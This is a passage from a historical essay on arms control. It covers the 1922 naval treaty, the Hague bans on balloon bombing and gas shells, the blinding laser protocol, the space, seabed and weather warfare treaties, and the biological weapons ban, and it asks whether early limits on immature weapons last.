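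Cost also helps to explain why the treaty limited battleships much more strictly than carriers. Most of the money was going to battleships, so a treaty meant to save money had to cut them. Carriers were still few and relatively cheap.

The recent war made agreement easier because voters widely blamed the pre-war arms race for helping to cause the war, and because Germany's defeat had removed one of the largest navies from the negotiations. In his foreword to the Goldstein and Maurer volume, the historian Ernest May writes that Hughes's public offer caught the admirals unprepared. At later conferences, naval officers had more influence and progress was slower.

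Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage. A secret American office under Herbert Yardley was reading Japanese diplomatic telegrams, and in late November 1921 it deciphered instructions that allowed the Japanese delegates to accept 60 per cent if necessary. Hughes held out for 60 per cent and got it. The intercepts helped him strike a harder bargain, but they do not explain why Tokyo was willing to settle at all.

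In return, the treaty barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, including the American Philippines and Guam. An American fleet sailing west would have had no strong base near Japan, which made a smaller Japanese fleet more useful. Japan also kept the new battleship Mutsu, which Hughes had wanted to scrap, and scrapped an older ship instead. To compensate for Mutsu, the treaty let the United States finish two ships and Britain build two.

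### Battleships and cruisers after 1922

The battleship limits restrained the three largest navies. Britain laid down its two permitted ships, Nelson and Rodney, in 1922 and no others until 1937. The United States and Japan laid down none before the treaty expired. In London in 1930, the three countries extended the pause in building to the end of 1936 and agreed to retire nine more ships, though they could keep three of these for training with reduced armament. France and Italy resumed building in the 1930s. All five navies could modernise old ships, adding as much as 3,000 tons to each for protection against aircraft and submarines.

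Much of the competition moved to cruisers. Each navy built cruisers close to the treaty's maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns because it expected its rivals to do the same. The 1927 Geneva talks failed to limit this race.

The London treaty of 1930 limited each country's cruiser fleet. The United States could have 18 cruisers with large guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12. The treaty allowed Japan about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in large-gun cruisers, 70 per cent in smaller-gun cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. Cruisers were an older type of ship than carriers, but a dispute between Britain and the United States delayed cruiser limits until eight years after the first carrier limits.

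### Whether the carrier limits bound anyone

By the end of 1936 the five navies had used very different shares of their allowances. The figures below are official tonnages, which governments sometimes understated. They omit Langley, which the US Navy was converting into a seaplane tender.

| | Limit (tons) | In service at the end of 1936 | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 | about 80,500 | about 54,500 |
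| Britain | 135,000 | about 115,000 | about 22,000 |
| Japan | 81,000 | about 68,000 | about 20,000 |
| France | 60,000 | about 22,000 | 0 |
| Italy | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |

The limit on total carrier tonnage did not constrain the American or Japanese navy for most of the 1920s, and it never constrained France or Italy. It began to matter in the 1930s. After finishing two large carriers, the United States had 69,000 tons left, and its planners considered dividing them among five ships of 13,800 tons each. The small carrier Ranger came from that plan. The navy then built two ships of about 20,000 tons each and used the remaining 14,700 or so for Wasp, another small carrier.

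The 27,000-ton limit on individual carriers had less effect than the limit on total carrier tonnage. Somogyi and Blanton credit the success of Japan's Shōkaku and Zuikaku, laid down after the treaty expired, partly to their freedom from treaty limits. Each ship displaced about 25,000 tons and would have met the old individual limit, but building them would have put Japan over its total.

The treaty had no inspections, so enforcement depended on governments reporting their ships honestly. It measured ships by standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for war but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Outside observers could not easily verify this weight, even though they could count ships. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga displaced about 36,000 tons, and the United States justified exceeding the 33,000-ton limit by claiming the 3,000-ton allowance for extra protection. Japan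 told other governments that its carrier Sōryū would displace 10,050 tons, but built it at nearly 16,000.

Japan also used a gap in the 1922 treaty, which counted only ships of more than 10,000 tons as carriers. In 1929 its navy laid down Ryūjō, a carrier designed at about 8,000 tons. The London treaty closed the gap the next year by counting carriers of every size.

The treaty's ceiling on carrier tonnage also did not limit aircraft, just as SALT I later did not limit warheads. American designers fit far more aircraft on each ship than the British did. Ranger carried about 76 on 14,500 tons, while Britain's Courageous carried 48 on 22,500. Aircraft also improved quickly, and by 1940 Japan's Zero fighter could fly at about 330 miles an hour.

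### Whether the treaty sped up carrier development

The treaty probably did more to encourage carriers than to hold them back. It barred the United States from completing Lexington and Saratoga as battlecruisers but allowed their conversion to carriers, which saved some of the money already spent. The finished ships could exceed 33 knots and carry about 80 aircraft, more than twice as many as Langley. Japan converted the battlecruiser Akagi and the battleship Kaga. (Somogyi and Blanton call Kaga a battlecruiser, but Hughes's 1921 proposal correctly lists it as a battleship.) Britain converted Courageous and Glorious, two lightly armoured battlecruisers from the First World War.

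May also recalls in the foreword that the political scientist Hedley Bull thought limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines. Bull warned American and Soviet negotiators that limiting only intercontinental nuclear weapons could have a similar effect. In a review of *Agents of Innovation*, Pearlman (2010) accepts the historian John Kuehn's argument that the freeze on battleships left the US Navy stronger by 1941.

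Britain's experience shows that the treaty was not enough to produce a strong carrier force. Britain had the same ceiling as the United States, began with more experience and also converted large hulls. Yet van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, judges that carrier aviation succeeded in the US Navy and did less well in the Royal Navy. One reason was that the Royal Air Force controlled Britain's naval aircraft from 1918 until the late 1930s. Hone and Mandeles (1987), in *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies*, note that the navies were coping with new technology, smaller budgets and arms treaties at the same time, so the treaty's effect is hard to separate from the others.

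In 1922 Salmond complained that the treaty restricted the battleship while leaving its most dangerous future enemy, the aircraft, free to develop. In 1925 the American admiral William Sims called the fast carrier "the capital ship of the future" (quoted in *Carrier Evolution IV*).

### Japan's exit

Many Japanese naval officers had resented the 60 per cent ratio from the start, and their influence grew after the London treaty and the army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931. In 1934 Japan demanded equality with Britain and the United States, and both refused. On 29 December Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. Under Article XXIII, notice by one country ended the treaty for all five signatories two years later.

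Japanese delegates walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they thought they could win a new naval arms race. In March the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty that did not limit total tonnage. The text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, kept the maximum size of a battleship at 35,000 tons and cut that of a carrier to 23,000. It also reduced the limit on battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 if Japan or Italy stayed out, and Japan did.

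The Washington limits expired on 31 December 1936. Britain laid down two battleships the next day. In November 1937 Japan laid down Yamato, which displaced about 64,000 tons and had 18-inch guns. Battleships could therefore still have grown much larger when the powers capped them in 1922.

The limits on battleships and carriers both lasted 14 years from signature and ended for the same political reason. Their equal duration doesn't support the claim that limits on mature weapons last longer, but it is only weak evidence against it, because Article XXIII required the two limits to end together.

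## Balloons, gas shells and blinding lasers: battlefield bans made before use

The carrier limits of 1922 came early but were loose. In a few cases states have gone further and banned a weapon before armies had used it on any scale. The first Hague peace conference, in 1899, adopted declarations against dropping bombs from balloons and against gas shells, and in 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind.

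### The five-year ban on bombing from balloons

Russia proposed the balloon ban, and a subcommittee first voted to make it permanent. A week later William Crozier, an American army captain, asked the delegates to limit it to five years. In his speech, reproduced in Hull's *The Two Hague Conferences* (1908), he accepted a ban on bombing from the balloons of 1899 because they could not be steered and carried little, so their bombs would hit soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. But he argued that a better balloon might one day strike the decisive point of a battle, shorten the fighting and spare everyone elsewhere. He asked the conference to "confine our action within the limits of our knowledge". Russia proposed a ten-year term instead, but the conference unanimously adopted five years.

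The declaration bound its members only in wars among themselves, and Britain never ratified it. It was in force from 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*.

By the second Hague conference in 1907, airships had improved much as Crozier had expected. During the conference, delegates learned that a German airship had flown at thirty miles an hour and that France planned an airship corps for the forts on its German frontier. Belgium proposed another five-year ban, and Britain suggested extending it to the end of a third peace conference. The conference approved this by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, but France, Germany and Russia voted against. Japan abstained, saying it saw little use in binding itself towards some powers while it had to keep up with the others.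 Britain, which had come to fear that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy, ratified this second ban in 1909.

The third conference never met, so the 1907 ban never expired, and lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* still lists it as in force. But it did not restrain the main military powers. In November 1911, during its war with the Ottoman Empire, Italy, which had not joined the declaration, carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane when one of its pilots dropped small bombs on Libya. By the end of the First World War, all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

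The Hague ban on attacks from balloons failed because the leading air powers declined to renew it once aircraft looked useful. Scharre and Lamberth blame the failure of the Hague rules on mistaken forecasts, but that explains little in this case. Although the delegates had airships in mind, they also banned "other new methods of a similar nature", which covered aeroplanes.

An expiry date makes an early ban easier to sign, because a government that has underrated the weapon gives it up for only a few years. But such a ban tends to last only if the weapon proves useless. It also matters whether the ban lapses or continues by default. The 1899 balloon ban ended unless states renewed it. The 1907 convention on naval mines had a seven-year term, but it continued after that for every member that did not formally leave, and it is still in force.

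### Mahan and the gas shell

The gas declaration had no expiry date. The Russian delegate, Captain Scheine, had wanted to ban all new explosives, and when that failed he proposed a ban on shells that spread poisonous gas. An Austrian delegate objected that every explosive gives off some harmful gas, so the final text covers only shells whose purpose is to spread such gas. Supporters compared gas to poisoned drinking water and feared that in a besieged city it would kill more civilians than ordinary shells.

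Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer famous for his books on sea power, cast the only vote against the ban in the subcommittee. He gave his government three reasons:

1. Nobody had a gas shell in practical use or had tested one adequately. The delegates could not know whether it would be decisive, or whether it would injure soldiers more than was necessary to disable them.
2. People had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, and every navy and army now used them.
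3. It was illogical to be tender about choking men with gas while allowing a torpedo to drown four or five hundred sailors at midnight.

Mahan thought that delegates could vote intelligently only after someone had produced a gas shell. Andrew White, who led the American delegation, was dissatisfied. He wrote in his diary that gas could kill women and children in towns, while torpedoes struck only military targets, but he felt that a layman could not overrule the experts. Britain also refused to sign, because the vote was not unanimous, but it accepted the declaration in 1907, leaving the United States alone outside it.

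Mahan's first reason is the best argument for waiting, and it applies to any weapon not yet built. The delegates misjudged how armies would use gas, but the informed vote Mahan wanted became possible only after armies were making gas in bulk.

### Gas from 1915 to 1993

Germany had joined the declaration. In January 1915 its artillery fired shells of an irritant chemical at Russian troops in Poland, with little effect in the cold. On 22 April, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. German officials argued that the declaration covered shells, not cylinders. Britain and France retaliated, and soon both sides were firing the gas shells that the declaration plainly banned. Estimates put the war's gas casualties at more than a million, including about 90,000 deaths.

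The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of all poisonous gases, however an army delivered them, and of bacteriological weapons. As Ford notes, it did not ban possession. Many governments joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind, so in practice the protocol banned only first use, and states kept stocks to deter an attack.

Italy nevertheless used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China from 1937. Ford's claim that nobody used gas as a weapon of war between 1939 and 1945 is broadly true of the fighting in Europe but not of China. Scharre and Lamberth think that fear of retaliation, not international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war. Both cases fit that view, since neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas.

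The United States went on to build a stock of chemical agents that peaked at nearly 30,000 tonnes, and the Soviet Union built one that peaked at about 40,000. Iraq used gas heavily against Iran in the 1980s and against its own Kurdish population. States did not sign the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1993. It bans development, production and possession as well as use, and requires members to destroy their stocks under international inspection. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared. Some members have violated the convention, including Syria, which used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

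The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention fits the claim that limits follow maturity. It came 94 years after the 1899 declaration against gas shells, when the Cold War was over. Armies had adopted the main agents, from chlorine to the nerve agent VX, between 1915 and about 1960.

### The laser weapons of 1995

A laser can burn a hole in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because the eye's lens focuses the beam to a tiny spot. Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse. A 50-millimetre binocular lens sends about fifty times as much light into the eye as a fully open 7-millimetre pupil would gather on its own. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and these could blind people by accident. The new weapons aimed the beam at sights, sensors and eyes.

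Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. When Sweden and Switzerland tried again at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes what followed in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four expert meetings on the weapons, the injuries and the law. Governments that opposed a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Campaigners had no victims to show, so in 1994 the ICRC published a brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with soldiers blinded by gas on the cover.

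By then lasers were close to production. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a portable laser, the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet said one of its main uses was "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reported that the United States had at least five laser weapons in prototype and had spent an estimated $400 million or more without fully fielding any. The most advanced, the Laser Countermeasure System, was a 42-pound device mounted on a rifle, which the US Army said could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. The Army planned to buy about 2,500. On 31 August 1995 it approved a $16.8 million contract for the first 50 and 25 low-power training versions.

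The next day the defence secretary, William Perry, announced that the United States prohibited lasers designed to blind permanently and supported negotiations to ban them. Until then the United States had been the only country to oppose a new protocol outright in the preparatory talks. Human Rights Watch's campaign and letters from members of Congress had prompted the Pentagon to review its policy. On 5 October, while negotiators in Vienna were settling the text, the Army was told to stop the rifle programme.

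Blinding lasers may have been used before they were banned. Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters* describes a 1987 CIA report that Soviet forces had deliberately blinded Chinese troops in 1969 and Afghan fighters some time after 1979, but few details are public. Human Rights Watch also cites reports of laser eye injuries in the Iran–Iraq war and the 1991 Gulf War. The ban still counts as an early limit because no army had yet issued such weapons in large numbers.

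### What the protocol bans and what it leaves free

Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons on 13 October 1995. It entered into force on 30 July 1998.

| | What the protocol requires | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Use | No use of laser weapons specifically designed, as their only combat function or one of several, to blind unaided eyes permanently | Range-finders, target markers, lasers that destroy sensors, and "dazzlers" that blind temporarily |
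| Transfer | No transfer of the banned weapons to any state or group | Sale of other lasers |
| Research, production and possession | Nothing | All of it |
| Accidental blindness | Feasible precautions, including training | Blindness as a side effect of legitimate use |

An eye counts as unaided even with glasses or contact lenses. Blindness means vision worse than 20/200, so a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. An eye specialist told delegates that this test measures blur and suits cataracts better than burnt retinas, but some delegates insisted on a numerical threshold.

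Ten states wanted the blinding laser protocol to ban production. Four others objected that this would need inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them, so the protocol has no verification. The delegates also dropped an Austrian clause on consulting each other about compliance. Human Rights Watch had warned that Perry's wording, which shaped the final text, protected weapons aimed at soldiers looking through binoculars or gunsights. Doswald-Beck replies that a laser cannot damage binoculars and can only blind the person holding them, so such an attack could not count as accidental. The text does not settle whether the protocol bans these attacks.

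The same conference had met mainly to strengthen the rules on land mines, but the talks on mines broke down, even though the same governments were negotiating over both weapons. Many armies already had mines and almost none had blinding lasers, which supports the claim that weapons are easier to restrict early. But mines were also far more useful, which could also explain the difference.

In *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998), Human Rights Watch complained that the United States was still developing lasers meant to attack eyes. It also obtained a 1996 American intelligence report that described Russia as the world leader in blinding lasers. Years later the Washington Free Beacon reported that Chinese forces had at least two types of laser gun, and Futurism's *Chinese Military's Blinding Laser Weapons Violate International Agreement* treated them as a breach of the ban. At least one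 was called a dazzler, which would be legal if its effects were temporary. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are, because the same beam may dazzle at long range and blind up close. Scharre and Lamberth judge that the ban has worked remarkably well so far, and there is no confirmed case of a member using a banned laser in war.

### Whether failed rules help later ones

Some scholars of international law argue that early rules should be judged both on whether they restrained the weapon and on whether later lawmakers built on them. Once states have regulated a weapon, they rarely stop altogether, and drafters of new rules look for old ones to copy. On this view, a ban that fails at first can still help bring about one that works.

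The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned small explosive projectiles. Britain later adopted the dum-dum, a bullet that expanded in the body without exploding, and argued that the ban did not cover it. In 1899 the Hague conference adopted a third declaration, which banned expanding bullets, partly because they resembled explosive ones. Britain wanted them for colonial wars and refused to accept the declaration until 1907.

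Bombing is a harder case. The next rules after 1907 were a 1923 draft that no power adopted, though the League of Nations cited the draft when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities. Detailed treaty rules followed only in 1977, after bombers had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians.

The legal descent of the gas bans is clear, since the 1925 Geneva Protocol refers to earlier treaties and the 1993 convention refers to the Protocol. It is less certain that the 1899 declaration made the later bans possible, because the gas attacks of the First World War might have produced the 1925 ban without any precedent. The general argument that early bans make later ones possible is also difficult to disprove, since a success at any later date can count in its favour. It supports signing early rules, which take little effort and may help later, but it gives little reassurance to a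 government that needs a limit to hold in the next war.

### Were these weapons worth having?

A common objection to early bans is that states give up only weapons they do not much want. Votes at the 1899 conference, reported by Hull and in Holls's *The Peace Conference at The Hague* (1900), give this objection some support.

| Proposed ban | Result |
|---|---|
| More powerful gunpowder | Rejected unanimously |
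| Field guns better than the best in use | Rejected, with 2 abstentions |
| New high explosives | Rejected, 12 to 9 |
| Automatic rifles | 9 for, 6 against, 6 abstentions, and no agreement |
| Submarines | 10 for, 9 against, and no agreement |
| Expanding bullets | Approved in committee, 20 to 2 |
| Gas shells | Adopted, with the United States and Britain opposed |
| Bombs from balloons | Adopted unanimously for five years |

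Russia was the only great power to vote against automatic rifles. France and several smaller states defended submarines as a weapon of the weak. The delegates accepted limits on weapons that were untried or, like the dum-dum, wanted mainly by one country. The dum-dum complicates the objection, because a weapon's value to one state can give its rivals a reason to ban it. Britain suspected that motive in 1899 and had a similar one for supporting the balloon ban in 1907.

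Blinding lasers fit the objection better. Human Rights Watch concluded from interviews with people in the American programmes that the weapons had very limited military use because they were heavy and expensive, and smoke or dust could weaken the beam. Kumst, in *The Case for Preventive Arms Control*, treats the protocol as a model but concedes that blinding lasers would have added little military value. The entire American purchase would have cost about $275 million, roughly 0.1 per cent of one year's military spending. The United States also kept the lasers it relied on.

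Gas is the main counter-example. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of it forces soldiers to wear masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot. States have still mostly refrained from using it, though their restraint in Europe from 1939 to 1945 depended on stocks both sides had already built.

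## Bans in orbit, on the seabed, in the weather and on biological weapons

The United States stayed out of the 1899 gas declaration and resisted the laser ban until weeks before negotiators adopted it. Between 1967 and 1977, however, it and the Soviet Union led the negotiations on four treaties, all still in force, that banned weapons before either country depended on them.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | What states had built or tried | What the treaty left free |
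|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | January 1967 | A Soviet missile that could enter orbit | Missiles that pass through space, non-nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Seabed Treaty | February 1971 | Design studies | Missile submarines, listening devices |
| Biological Weapons Convention | April 1972 | American and Soviet weapons, Japanese attacks on China | Research, defensive work |
| Environmental Modification Convention | May 1977 | American cloud seeding over Indochina | Research, small and brief effects |

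### Nuclear weapons in orbit

In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. It damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, and its radiation made large parts of space hazardous to spacecraft for five years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The next year the UN General Assembly called on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The request was non-binding, and The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* reports that the Soviet Union agreed to it only on condition that nobody would inspect its payloads before launch.

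A bomb kept permanently in orbit was a poor weapon. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, while the planet turns 22.5 degrees beneath it. Its path therefore shifts by about 2,500 kilometres at the equator on each circuit, and it passes close to any one city only once or twice a day. A country would need dozens of satellites to be able to strike that city at any moment. A missile in a silo could hit the city in half an hour, and engineers could repair the missile.

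The Outer Space Treaty turned the UN request into a binding rule. Article IV forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, install them on the Moon or station them in space "in any other manner". The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted the earlier UN text to leave room for nuclear-armed missile interceptors in orbit, but the treaty bans them.

The treaty gives no one the right to inspect a satellite. American negotiators had orders to walk out if access to satellites became a requirement. In 1966 the Joint Chiefs warned that the United States could not tell whether a satellite carried a nuclear weapon. Other officials accepted that a disguised bomb might be impossible to identify. But they argued that one bomb would not upset the strategic balance, and that a useful force would need many bombs and launches, which the United States would notice.

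The Soviet Union was already testing a missile that came close to the banned weapon. It first flew in 1965, according to West and Vyse's *Arms Control in Outer Space* (2022). The missile put a warhead of two to three megatons into a low orbit, then fired a small rocket to slow the warhead and drop it on its target before it completed a circuit. An ordinary missile would climb to about 1,200 kilometres over the Arctic, where American radars could easily see it. The orbital missile could take the longer route over Antarctica, at about 150 kilometres. At that height, a radar would first see the warhead about 1,400 kilometres away, three minutes before it arrived.

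Defence Secretary Robert McNamara announced the tests in November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect, and said that they did not break it. He argued that the test vehicles carried no nuclear warhead and came down before completing an orbit, and that the treaty did not ban developing a weapon. State Department officials objected privately that nothing in the text limited the ban to full orbits. The White House overruled them, and the department later maintained that even a test with a live warhead would have been legal. The Space Review attributes this leniency mainly to the administration's need for Soviet help in finishing the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

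The Soviet Union then built 18 silos for the missile and activated the first unit in August 1969, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*. The missile was too inaccurate to threaten American missile silos, and from the early 1970s American satellites could detect the heat of a launch whichever way the missile flew. SALT II banned such systems in 1979, and the Soviet Union dismantled its own in the early 1980s.

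In almost sixty years, no state is known to have broken Article IV by stationing a nuclear weapon in space, but for most of that time no state had a strong reason to. Stein's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) explains why that may be changing for Russia. During the Cold War, Moscow needed to destroy only a few American satellites and could attack them one at a time. Now it faces large commercial networks such as Starlink, which Ukraine's army uses, and American plans for missile interceptors in orbit. A single nuclear explosion could disable many of these satellites, though it would harm Russian ones too. In 2024 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said publicly that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon.

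Partial-orbit weapons have also returned. China tested one in 2021, and in response The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* reopened the old legal question. In May 2026, Russia announced a successful test of its Sarmat missile, which can fly the southern route. The same month, experts met in Geneva to discuss how to verify compliance with Article IV. The resulting report, Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), concludes that no single method would be enough. It recommends combining launch-site inspections, radiation detectors and satellite tracking, without renegotiating the treaty.

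### Missiles on the sea floor

In the 1960s American engineers studied ways to launch nuclear missiles from the seabed, but nobody built such a system. A missile might sit in a capsule on the bottom until a signal released it to float up and fire. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI described the obstacles in its survey of the deep ocean. Pressure at 2,000 feet is about 60 times that at the surface, and radio waves barely penetrate sea water. The lowest frequencies reach further but carry only simple coded messages, so commanders would have had trouble controlling the launchers.

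The United States had a long lead in ocean technology. SIPRI calculated that US federal spending on ocean research rose from about $25 million in 1956 to $530 million in 1970. Canada, the next-largest spender for which SIPRI had figures, spent less than a tenth as much in the late 1960s. SIPRI found no reliable Soviet figure, and the US Navy's chief oceanographer admitted that the Americans could only guess that they were ahead in naval uses.

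The American military opposed a ban on seabed weapons, as a country with a clear lead would be expected to. In June 1968 the deputy defence secretary circulated a memorandum on the points that officials had settled (Nitze, 1968, *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)*). They agreed that geography made seabed weapons more useful to the United States than to the Soviet Union, but also that most fixed launchers at sea would cost more than submarines or silos, and that a ban would not affect any weapon the Pentagon had or planned.

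The Joint Chiefs still objected to a seabed ban in April 1969, in papers forwarded to the defence secretary with *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense* (Ware, 1969). They argued that nobody yet understood the oceans well enough to know what the United States would give up by signing a treaty, much as Mahan had argued about gas shells seventy years earlier. They called a ban "clearly advantageous to the USSR", which had plenty of land for missiles and poor access to deep water.

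*Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* reports that the Chiefs' own staff expected to lose the argument. Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency, had a practical reason for pressing ahead. He told Kissinger that the seabed was the only subject at the Geneva disarmament talks that seemed negotiable (*Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*, 1969). In a public message to the talks, quoted in Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*, Nixon said that he wanted to "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start".

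In the seabed talks, the United States and the Soviet Union swapped their usual positions on inspection. The Soviet draft of March 1969 would have banned all military installations on the seabed and allowed inspections. The Pentagon opposed an inspection clause because the United States had more equipment on the sea floor than any other country, while the Soviet Union had almost nothing to inspect. In August the Soviet Union agreed to limit the ban to nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Smith (1969) called this a substantial move towards the American position in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*. Washington had already assured its NATO allies that its draft would not affect surveillance or missile submarines, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*.

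The Seabed Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons, or launchers and stores built for them, on the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast. Members may observe one another's activities there if they do not interfere. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, members reviewed the treaty three times, most recently in 1989, and in 1992 governments judged further reviews unnecessary. No violation is publicly known. Both superpowers already had missile submarines, which could hide by moving and return to port for repairs.

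### Rain as a weapon

From March 1967 to July 1972, American aircraft tried to make it rain harder on the roads that North Vietnam used to send troops and supplies south through Laos. Crews flew about 2,600 missions and released more than 47,000 cartridges of silver iodide or lead iodide into clouds. These crystals are structured much like ice, so very cold water droplets freeze onto them, grow heavy and fall. Planners hoped to soften the roads, cause landslides and wash out river crossings.

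The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that cloud seeding had raised rainfall by up to 30 per cent in limited areas. Nobody could confirm this without knowing how much rain would have fallen anyway. The operation was secret until a newspaper columnist wrote about it in 1971, and the Pentagon gave the Senate a full account only in 1974. By then the Senate had voted 82 to 10 for a treaty against weather warfare. The superpowers submitted identical drafts in August 1975, and the convention entered into force on 5 October 1978, according to the ICRC's *The ENMOD Convention* (2026).

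Members promise not to use "environmental modification techniques having widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" to destroy, damage or injure another member. The techniques are deliberate manipulations of natural processes, such as changing weather patterns or causing tidal waves. The negotiators recorded the meaning of the threshold in a separate set of understandings, which are not part of the convention itself, as UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* explains:

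- Widespread effects cover several hundred square kilometres.
- Long-lasting effects continue for months, or about a season.
- Severe effects seriously disrupt or harm human life, natural resources or the economy.

The Environmental Modification Convention bans the hostile use of techniques whose effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Because any one of the three is enough, *ENMOD*, from the Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare at West Point, argues that the threshold is quite low. Many other lawyers think the convention covers only futuristic techniques, partly because the negotiators' own examples included earthquakes and tidal waves.

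The convention might not have banned the operation that prompted it. Seeding clouds over a large part of Laos for a whole rainy season could meet the tests of area and duration, but an American lawyer could have argued that muddy roads are neither destruction nor injury. The convention also allows research and peaceful cloud seeding, and no member has made a formal complaint under it. The United States gave up little by signing, because it had stopped the operation five years earlier and could not show how well the seeding had worked.

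### Whether early timing made these bans last

Canfil closely examined two cases, deep-sea launchers and weather weapons, to find out when states restrict a weapon in advance. The records on both, and on bombs in orbit, suggest that states accepted the bans more because the weapons had poor prospects than because it was early. Officials knew in 1968 that seabed launchers would cost more than the alternatives. When one side wanted something close to a banned weapon, it kept it. The Soviet Union deployed its partial-orbit missile, and the United States protected its listening devices.

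Some further evidence comes from around 1980, when the Pentagon reviewed about thirty ways to protect a new land-based missile from a Soviet attack, including keeping it in orbit and mooring it to the sea floor. It chose neither, but cost and practical difficulties would have counted heavily against both ideas even without a treaty.

An early ban may still help keep an unattractive weapon that way, because no engineers spend their careers fixing its faults. This effect is hard to measure because the only evidence is that nothing happened. In 1972 the superpowers accepted a ban on a weapon that one of them badly wanted, which is a harder test.

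### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

Biological weapons spread disease with living organisms or poison people with toxins, the poisons that organisms produce. Japan killed large numbers of Chinese civilians during the Second World War with plague-infected fleas and contaminated water. The United States began its own programme in 1943 and by the 1960s had weapons that spread several diseases. In a 1965 trial in the Pacific, jets released live germs upwind of tugboats carrying caged monkeys.

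The 1972 ban on biological weapons was only partly an early limit. Japan had already used them and both superpowers had some, but neither superpower had made them an important part of its forces.

In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve gas, and critics were already attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in spring 1969. The resulting paper, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), shows how little the government knew about Soviet chemical and biological weapons. The chemical weapons were easier to study than the biological ones, but the State Department still thought the evidence too thin to judge the size of the chemical stockpile. The Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed.

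On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense. He added toxins three months later. His public reason was that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Germs take days to make soldiers ill, many germs die in sunlight, and a change of wind can carry them back to the army that released them.

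Nixon also thought the United States did not need biological weapons. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that if anyone used germs against the country, "we'll nuke 'em". The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised Kissinger, argued that germ weapons were potentially cheap, so American research would mostly show poorer countries how to threaten a nuclear power. Renouncing them was also good politics, since it answered some of the criticism over Vietnam without giving up tear gas, herbicides or the chemical arsenal.

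In 1970 the World Health Organization estimated that an aircraft releasing 50 kilograms of anthrax upwind of a city of 500,000 people could kill 95,000 and make another 125,000 ill. The United States could still do without biological weapons because its nuclear weapons were faster and more certain. A government that had no nuclear weapons, or saw a use for biological weapons alongside them, might decide differently.

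According to the Office of the Historian, the announcement was meant to prepare for Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol and a new convention on biological weapons. The Senate did not approve either until December 1974.

### A ban defined by purpose

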